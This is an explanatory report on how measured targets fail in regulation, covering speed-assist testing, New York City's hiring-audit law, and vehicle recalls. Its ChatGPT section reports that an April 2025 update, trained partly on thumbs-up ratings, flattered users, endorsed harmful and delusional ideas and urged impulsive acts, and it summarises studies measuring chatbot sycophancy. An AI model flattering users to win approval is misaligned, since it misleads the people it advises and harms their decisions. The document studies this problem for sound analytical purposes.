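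In 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety centre, instead counted mistakes at each change of speed limit. Its team drove an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y for just over 4,500 miles and recorded whether each car showed the new limit correctly, Auto Express reported. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that the worst car was right for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes. The best car scored 98.4% and 90.3%. On a commute with 40 changes of limit, the worst car would get about ten wrong.

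Thatcham tested only three models and did not use an official approval route, but its results show that a car could reach the legal threshold and still be wrong at a quarter of the moments when a driver most needs the information. If the car misses the start of a 30 km/h zone, it gives no warning there, and if it misses the end, it sounds a false alarm.

### Whether drivers slow down or switch it off

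A Belgian driving simulator experiment gives some evidence that warnings reduce speeding. Thirty-four professional truck drivers drove more slowly, and spent less of the distance above the limit, when they saw the limit and received visual and audible warnings. But the drive without warnings came first, so practice may have contributed, and the drivers may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

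ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that, of more than 500 truck drivers surveyed, 16% said they turned off ISA and 56% said they turned off lane keeping, which steers a vehicle back into its lane. Car drivers may well turn off ISA more often, because truckers may hear fewer of its warnings. Trucks have speed limiters, and the regulation suspends many ISA warnings near the limiter's maximum speed. In Brake's survey, 35% of drivers said they had switched off at least one safety feature, but two-thirds wanted ISA and two other systems to be compulsory.

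The FIA, the international motoring federation, reported on a survey of more than 13,500 members of European motoring clubs. The survey did not cover ISA. It found that 69% of members often or always used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, while about a third turned lane keeping off. Members considered lane keeping less reliable than adaptive cruise control, which suggests that reliability affects whether drivers use a system.

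Motoring journalists describe similar irritation with ISA. Auto-Medienportal, a German news service, blames false alarms on outdated maps and on signs hidden by branches, dirt or parked lorries. It quotes the motoring club ADAC, which considers the off switch sensible because it believes ISA has not been tested enough. These reports help to explain why drivers might disable ISA, but they don't show how many do.

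The regulation requires carmakers to report better data to approval authorities: how much of the time or distance drivers have ISA on, and how often they obey or override the limits it shows. The authorities pass combined figures to the Commission, which was to assess the different types of feedback by the end of 2025. But carmakers can collect the data from their own test fleets or from owners who volunteer. Drivers who dislike ISA may be less likely to volunteer, so the figures could make it look more popular than it is.

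### The case for annoying the driver

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, wants vehicles to help drivers keep to speed limits as part of a wider set of measures. ETSC (2026) quotes the Commission's estimate that speed plays a part in about 30% of fatal crashes. It also quotes the Commission's estimate that a pedestrian hit by a car has a 90% chance of surviving at 30 km/h but only 20% at 50 km/h. Estimates of survival at 50 km/h vary widely, but the risk of death rises steeply with speed. In towns, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up almost 70% of the people killed.

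Even on this view, which puts a pedestrian's life far above a driver's annoyance, annoyance matters because an annoyed driver can switch the device off. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sound cuts speeding by 10% among drivers who leave it on, and 80% of drivers do, so speeding falls by 8% overall. A pedal that pushes back might cut speeding by 40% but stay on in only 30% of cars, for an overall cut of 12%. Pedestrians would then be safer with the pedal, even though drivers would prefer the sound, unless the drivers who switched the pedal off were also those who sped the most. The makers' data should eventually provide real figures.

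ETSC argues that several technical standards under the EU's 2019 vehicle safety law fell short, partly because of industry pressure, though it does not single out ISA. The Commission plans to evaluate the law's safety measures in 2027. But in December 2025 it proposed a ten-year freeze on new safety requirements for small electric cars, to limit development costs. ETSC objects that people will mostly drive these cars in towns, among pedestrians and cyclists.

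### Euro NCAP's road tests

A rating organisation can raise its standards without waiting for a new law. Euro NCAP, which publishes star ratings for cars in Europe, now checks on public roads how accurately a car recognises speed limits. Its tests cover about 1,200 miles in at least three countries, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. That is nearly five times the distance of the legal test. Euro NCAP had rated the speed assistance in two of Thatcham's three cars "adequate", so its earlier ratings did not guarantee accuracy either.

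The new tests are meant to encourage systems that drivers accept. They should help, since drivers have less reason to switch ISA off if it gives fewer false alarms. Because ISA counts toward a car's overall star rating, makers also have a reason to improve it even if buyers use the rating only to judge their own safety. But acceptance depends on more than accuracy, and a road test cannot show whether owners still leave the system on after six months.

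If Euro NCAP scored cars by how many owners leave intelligent speed assistance (ISA) on, a carmaker could raise its score by making the warning too faint to bother anyone. Euro NCAP would also need to know whether drivers slow down, and carmakers already have to report figures on both to the authorities.

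## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on published figures to help job applicants, much as crash ratings help people choosing a car. Employers that use certain kinds of software to screen people must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and post the results online. The city council passed the law in 2021 and enforcement began in July 2023, so researchers have had time to see what employers publish.

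### What an employer has to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, describes these in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) as tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques and substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring or promotion. Software that scores CVs and sends only the top fifth to a recruiter could qualify, because early screening counts as an employment decision. The law does not cover software that looks for promising people who have not applied.

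The law places duties on employers and employment agencies for jobs based at least part of the time in a New York office and for remote jobs attached to one. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, who have no duties under the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) explains that the city has no regulatory power over developers based elsewhere.

Before using a tool, the employer must make sure the tool was audited within the past year. The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped develop the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve or license auditors. The employer then posts a summary that gives the results, the source of the data and the number of applicants in each group.

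Employers must also give candidates who live in the city 10 business days' notice of any such tool and the characteristics it assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation, for example for a disability, but employers do not have to offer everyone a human reviewer.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

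Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the software picks 200 of them at random. On average it picks 120 men and 80 women, or 20% of each group. The ratio of those two selection rates is 1, the best possible result on this measure, but the software is useless for finding good candidates. If a quarter of all the applicants could do the job well, about a quarter of the 200 could too.

Now suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to another employer, whose software picks 150 of the men (30%) and 105 of the women (21%). The impact ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.7. The audit summary would show the same ratio whether the software tests a skill that the job requires, so that most of the people it picked will do well, or rewards applicants who mention golf, in which case the employer has turned away women for no good reason.

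Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the 0.7 ratio but sets no pass mark. A separate federal guideline, the "four-fifths rule", generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. This is a rule of thumb. An employer below 0.8 may be able to justify its procedure, and an employer above it may still be discriminating. Unbiased software can also produce a ratio below 0.8 by chance. In the random example, this would happen for either men or women in about one draw in eleven.

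An employer with too little data of its own may use test data, and the city has set no requirements for that data. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to November 2024. In some, a random-number function had supplied the applicants' scores, much as in the random example. Such an audit tends to produce ratios near 1 however the tool treats real people. Test data were fairly rare, though, and three-quarters of the audit reports used records of real applicants.

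Real records can also mislead. If a tool gives scores instead of picking people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women do, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of those are men, 8% of men and 2% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25. The audit can miss this disparity even when the employer isn't trying to hide anything, because the city's rules specify the median.

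### Tools and people outside the audit

The city's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the definition if an employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. If an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and the CV 20%, it needs no audit as long as it never uses the score to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Another employer using the same software would need an audit if it gave the score 41% and the interview 39%.

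*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it. Employers therefore make the first judgement about whether their own tools are covered, much as companies do when they self-assess under the EU AI Act. Job applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is exempt.

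The audit also does not cover age or disability. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a tutoring company that settled a federal lawsuit over claims that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A New York audit would not check for this kind of age discrimination.

An auditor may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because chance can distort the ratio for a small group. If 20 of 1,000 applicants are Native Hawaiian and a tool picks a fifth of all applicants at random, it will pick four of the 20 on average. But it is almost as likely to pick three, which would give the group a ratio of about 0.75. The rule makes less sense for large audits. Among 100,000 applicants, a group of 1,900 is big enough to measure, but the auditor may still omit it. Wright and colleagues found that employers omitted a fifth of all impact ratios under this rule, mostly for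 Indigenous groups.

The calculation also leaves out applicants who do not state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, this information was missing for at least some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they recalculated the results as if all the missing people belonged to one group. Suppose a tool picks 50 of 100 men, 40 of 100 women and none of another 50 applicants who did not state their sex. The published ratio is 0.8. If all 50 were women, the tool would have picked 40 of 150 women, and the true ratio would be 0.53.

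On this assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues admit that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

The audit does not test validity, which is whether the tool's scores predict job performance. Consumer Reports describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for her English. An interviewer that was equally wrong about everyone could still have a perfect impact ratio.

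The lack of a validity test weakens the law as a check on discrimination, which makes it a drafting gap, though it looks like a scope gap because the council was not trying to prevent bad hiring. A ratio of 0.7 is much easier to defend if the tool measures something the job needs. Without evidence of validity, a reader cannot tell whether the difference between the groups is justified.

### Searching 391 employers' websites

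Wright and colleagues tested whether a determined applicant could find the published audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers. The researchers chose the employers at random from a list mostly of firms that hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers checked the students' findings.

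| Employers | Number | Audit found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages, and they confused the audits with diversity statements and privacy notices. None of the audits they found contained enough explanation to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

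The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use hiring software, may have decided that its software is exempt, or may have commissioned an audit and kept the results private. Some may have sent notices by email, which the students would have missed because they did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the rest are violating the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

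The search took place only a few months after enforcement began, so some employers may still have been looking for an auditor. But Gerchick and colleagues, who spent hundreds of hours searching until November 2024, still found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year.

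### Flattering results

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings can be reconciled because one report can contain many ratios. Wright and colleagues' ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they occur independently, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one low ratio. This calculation is rough because low ratios probably cluster in certain tools, but it shows that an employer could truthfully advertise that 98% of its ratios were above 0.8 even when one group was doing badly.

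The published results may also be better than the unpublished ones. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, most of them involved in auditing, between July and December 2023. Wright and colleagues report that auditors in these interviews said many and perhaps most tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors who also sell advice on reducing bias have a reason to describe bias as common, and 16 interviews cannot establish how common low ratios or unpublished audits are. But Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

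The law gives employers the most reason to withhold audit results when the results are bad, which is when applicants would benefit most from seeing them. A single violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and an employer pays nothing if nobody notices. A published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants sue for far more.

Even an honest auditor may struggle to get a reliable result. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors often resisted handing over data. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. Another auditor said that the guidance on selecting data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick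 rows that would give stellar results".

The auditors' customers are employers and vendors, not the applicants the law is meant to protect. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the two groups had very different needs and that it was not the firm's job to satisfy both.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an assessment of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

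The city relied mainly on complaints, and Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that it received very few. This was predictable, because the city asks people who complain to name the tool and describe any notice they received, and an applicant whose employer never sent a notice probably doesn't know that a tool was used. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% of them never reached the responsible department.

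The department had also reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. As with the FDA's factory inspections, the result depended heavily on who checked and how.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, promising to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. In a speech this autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing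 existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

More staff should help the department catch employers that post incomplete audits. The narrow definition will remain a problem, because an inspector can check a website in minutes but would have to investigate a company's hiring decisions to learn how much weight a recruiter gave the software's score.

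### What the law achieved

In *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), New York's Public Advocate, an elected city official, describes the law as the first of its kind in the nation. Some of its faults are to be expected in a first attempt. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law was like the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the later ones can be better. Another auditor said the audits had prompted clients to think about using AI responsibly and to document their systems.

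The law also produced evidence, which Gerchick and colleagues made easier to study by turning the 116 audits, from 31 organisations, into a public dataset. They could criticise the missing data and random test scores only because the law required employers to disclose something. They recommend some fairly cheap improvements, such as a central register of audits and a rule that employers must file an audit before they use a tool. Groves and colleagues want future laws to hold developers accountable too, which would make it harder for vendors to withhold data.

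Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whereas New York's audit law only requires them to measure that effect. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's, according to Cunningham and Witt, but it requires notices without audits. That may spare employers some poor audits, but it also loses the figures that audits provide. In the Cornell search, the notices were even harder to find than the audits.

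### Symbolic compliance

A weak audit could do more harm if courts began to treat it as proof of fairness. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that something similar happened with earlier employment law. In her account, civil rights statutes banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do about it. Employers responded by creating visible structures, such as anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and diversity offices, which managers and lawyers came to regard as compliance. Judges started to mention these structures in rulings, then treated them as relevant evidence, and eventually deferred to them, often without asking whether they worked.

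Edelman called such structures "symbolic" because they display a commitment to the law whether or not they change how a company treats people. A complaint procedure can stop harassment if managers act on complaints. But if managers punish the people who complain, a court that credits the company for the procedure rewards it for something that made employees worse off.

Edelman's account differs from Goodhart's law because the standard itself changes. When a school teaches to the test, the pupils' education suffers, but everyone can still agree on what education is. In Edelman's account, the courts' view of what the law requires moves towards what companies already do, so critics can no longer point to a gap between a company's practice and the law.

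New York City's bias audit law gives employers no immunity from discrimination claims, and the city tells them to follow anti-discrimination law whatever their audit shows. But some companies present audits as verdicts. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that said tools had "passed" its standards even when data on race or sex were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which the same auditor had failed a tool.

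Under Connecticut's law, using an automated tool will be no defence against a charge of discrimination, but courts may consider evidence that the employer tested the tool for bias. This could encourage serious testing if judges ask whose data the auditor used and which cut-off the employer applied. If they looked only at the published ratio, they would be reassured even about the tool that put 40 men in its top 50.

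## ChatGPT in April 2025: what happened when user approval was the target

Products can serve people badly even when they comply with the law and users like them. In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, partly on users' approval and tested it on a small group, who liked it. The company withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had started flattering users.

### The GPT-4o update

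The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

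The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

Before release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test results were favourable. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, but no release test checked for it, so the update passed the company's private assurance process despite breaking one of its own rules.

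OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful and delusional ideas.

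Users liked the update in tests, but many complained after its release. One likely reason is that a single compliment is pleasant, and people notice flattery only after the chatbot has praised everything they type. OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

### How approval turns into agreement

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into a café. An honest answer warns her that the rent is too high, and a flattering one calls the plan brilliant. In this invented example, the main reward signal favours the honest answer and the thumbs signal favours the flattering one:

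| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

Training favours the honest answer when thumbs ratings count for less than 37.5% of the total, and the flattering answer when they count for more. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting flattery. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, and it is hard to notice because the woman presses the button within seconds, while the café might take two years to fail.

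Approval is still useful information. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users are good at judging whether a recipe worked or a program ran, but much worse at judging advice on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

User ratings are not the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three benchmarks to test three small open models after each stage of training. Before any training on people's preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The researchers suspect that the sycophancy comes from the example answers developers choose for an earlier stage of training. These results don't contradict OpenAI's account, since the models learned from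 prepared datasets and not from live thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But a company that stopped training on those ratings could still have a sycophantic chatbot.

### Cheng and colleagues' experiments

The best-known evidence that flattery does harm is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in Science after an October 2025 preprint. The study first compared 11 models with people. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do about 50% more often than human advisers did. The models also endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of 2,000 cases from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

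The Decoder describes a case in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read one reply, which either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them. The table compares the people who received support with those who received criticism.

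| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants still rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, had more trust in the chatbot that gave them and were more inclined to use it again. A company choosing between the two chatbots by user ratings would have picked the one that left people less willing to apologise.

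The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. They mostly measured what people intended to do. In the live chats, nobody knew who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, which avoid that problem.

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did include people who received no AI advice, and its results are more encouraging. The 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their first leaning on average, and they made smaller errors on questions with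 a correct answer. The opposing arguments, though fewer, were apparently still informative.

When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, most of the movement disappeared. Participants also found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Users seem to prefer agreement to criticism but not to want unlimited flattery, which fits the complaints about GPT-4o. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm when someone's ego is involved, and ego is more likely to be involved in a quarrel with a friend than in an investment.

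### Sycophancy in 2026

Newer models still flatter people, by several measures. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four chatbots 1,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be at fault, and checked whether the answers validated the author, softened the criticism or accepted the author's framing. They also described 1,000 conflicts from each side in turn and counted how often a chatbot told both parties that they were not to blame. The table combines all four measures:

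| Model | Sycophantic in the consumer app | Sycophantic through the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Researchers nearly always test models through the developer interface, while the public uses the app. For three of the four models, the usual test would have understated what the public gets, much as laboratory tests understated cars' emissions on the road. But the totals probably overstate the harm, because softened criticism can be tact.

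The AI company Anthropic reported a far lower figure for its own product. In its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which users asked for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. These were everyday conversations, and in most of them the user had probably done nothing wrong. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in a test on difficult relationship conversations. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often gave "wet blanket" answers, which discourage the user too much.

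### Measuring benefit instead of satisfaction

A low sycophancy score does not show that a chatbot helps anyone. A chatbot that warned every would-be café owner about the rent would score well but be wrong whenever the rent was reasonable. To find out whether users benefit, a company has to measure something other than their reaction to the answer, and each obvious alternative has problems.

*Later outcomes* are the most direct evidence. The company could check whether the café is still open after two years, but by then it will have replaced the model several times. Good advice also sometimes turns out badly, and the woman might have ignored the chatbot or made the same decision without it. Randomly assigning users to versions would deal with luck and most other differences between people, but it would not settle whether the outcome was good if she earns less and enjoys her work more. The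 company would also have to contact users about private matters. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show what people did next, and suggests interviewing users afterwards.

Measuring *regret* lets people judge the outcome by their own values. A company could ask users three months later whether they wished they had acted differently. If 30% of users regretted their decision with the old version and 27% with the new one, the company would need about 3,500 responses per group to detect the difference reliably, which is very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users. But people regret sensible gambles that fail, and flattery can prevent regret without improving the decision. If a chatbot convinces someone that he was right to insult his brother, he may never regret it. Flattery can also distort confidence as a measure. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic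 chatbot increased people's certainty more than the ordinary one did, but apparently improved their accuracy less.

*Expert judgement* is available before release. An accountant can read the advice about the café and notice that it ignores the rent. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers were closer to the truth than its A/B tests. But experts are expensive and may substitute their own values for the user's. They can also make the same mistake. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result of their experiment, and 82% wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further towards their first leaning. Predicting an average effect on behaviour is harder than spotting a bad answer, so it makes more sense to check experts' judgements against outcomes than to ignore them.

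A sensible company would use experts to decide whether to release an update, then follow up with a random sample of users to find out whether the experts were right. The follow-up would still leave out the brother, who never used the chatbot and might have wanted an apology. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, half of the participants who received supportive replies apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with three-quarters of those who received criticism.

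OpenAI's remedies partly addressed the problem. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should be a better guide than a thumbs-up but still measures users' approval rather than whether they benefit.

### The law in April 2025

No law then in force required OpenAI to test for flattery before releasing the update. The EU AI Act had banned certain manipulative techniques since February 2025, but only where they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator might have shown this for particular conversations, but was very unlikely to do so within four days. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply, and a general-purpose chatbot is not on the high-risk list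 just because people ask it for advice. Consumer law prohibits misleading claims, but praising users' bad ideas is a different problem. Cheng and colleagues still described sycophancy as "currently unregulated" in 2026.

The update could also have passed under both of the main definitions of quality. ISO 9001 focuses on customers, so the favourable A/B tests would have counted as evidence of quality unless an auditor treated honest advice as an implied need. Under EN 18286's definition, a chatbot that broke no regulatory requirement had no defect.

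### What companion-chatbot laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 243*, passed in October 2025, covers "companion" chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes like customer service or productivity. ChatGPT has many other uses, so the law probably covers it.

The operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
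- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users in crisis to a helpline;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine;
- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions for those minors;
- report each year from July 2027 how many crisis referrals it made and what protocols it has.

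People whom a violation injures can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The crisis protocol covers the most dangerous kind of agreement, since a chatbot that goes along with a suicidal user could contribute to a death, but the law does not otherwise address flattery. Disclosure is unlikely to help. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. The second group trusted the reply less, but the flattery influenced them just as much. The annual reports will not show much about whether users benefit, because a rise in referrals could mean that the operator has become better at noticing distress or that more of its users are in distress.

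According to an analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier draft would also have stopped operators from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more "engagement, usage, or response rates". This provision might have covered training on user approval, but it could also have covered almost any improvement, since people use a better chatbot more. Legislators removed it, so the final law does not cover flattery.

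Washington State's law, which takes effect in January 2027, does mention flattery. Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, a version of the bill from before the governor signed it, requires operators to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". The duty applies only if the operator knows the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. Oregon also restricts manipulative ways of keeping users engaged, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

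Washington's rule would have covered little of what went wrong in April 2025. Most people who ask a chatbot about a marriage or a café are adults. Praise is also only one form of sycophancy, and a chatbot can take a user's side in a quarrel without praising them. If the final law keeps the word "designed", an operator could say, as OpenAI did, that it did not intend the effect.

Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* objects that "excessive praise" is a subjective standard that leaves operators guessing how to comply. The objection is reasonable, because the bill doesn't specify how much praise is too much. A regulator could set a numerical limit if it tested the app people actually use. It would also have to count needlessly discouraging answers, because otherwise an operator could meet the limit with a chatbot that always tells teenagers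 their plans will fail.

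## Recalls and liability: legal tests that compliance does not settle

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update although no law required it to. By contrast, American law requires carmakers to fix safety defects even in cars that meet every technical standard, and a court can make them pay for injuries the defects cause. The EU is about to extend its liability rules to software.

### Two grounds for a recall

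The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 provides two grounds for a recall. A carmaker must notify owners and offer a remedy, usually a free repair, if a car breaches a federal safety standard or has a safety-related defect. The standards cover specific things such as brakes, lights and seat belts. The second ground applies even if the car meets every standard, and depends on whether the car creates an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. If the maker disagrees, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall and defend the order in court.

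For example, a floor mat might slide forward and trap the accelerator pedal. No federal test covers floor mats, so the car may have passed every test, but NHTSA can still treat it as defective.

A part can also be legally defective when it fails because of misuse. In 1975 a federal appeals court considered General Motors trucks whose wheels had failed, often because owners had overloaded the trucks with heavy campers. The court held that a part can be defective if it fails in a significant number of cases in normal operation, which includes abuse the maker could reasonably foresee.

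### The Autopilot investigation

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use:

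| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver overrode Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Driver was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more advanced system | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded, for example because another vehicle was at fault | 377 | 15 |

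The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of those, it was visible for at least five seconds, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to cover about 140 metres. In 82% of the 135 incidents with braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

For years, Autopilot monitored drivers by relying on the force of their hands on the steering wheel. Some owners wedged an orange or a water bottle into the wheel to trick it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Passing the car's check did not show that an honest driver was paying attention either, since someone could hold the wheel while reading a phone. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed even though they met Tesla's criteria for engagement.

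Compared with rival systems, Autopilot combined weak monitoring with unusually few limits on its use. It also switched Autosteer off when drivers tried to correct the steering, which could discourage them from intervening. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" invited too much trust. In its closing summary, the agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

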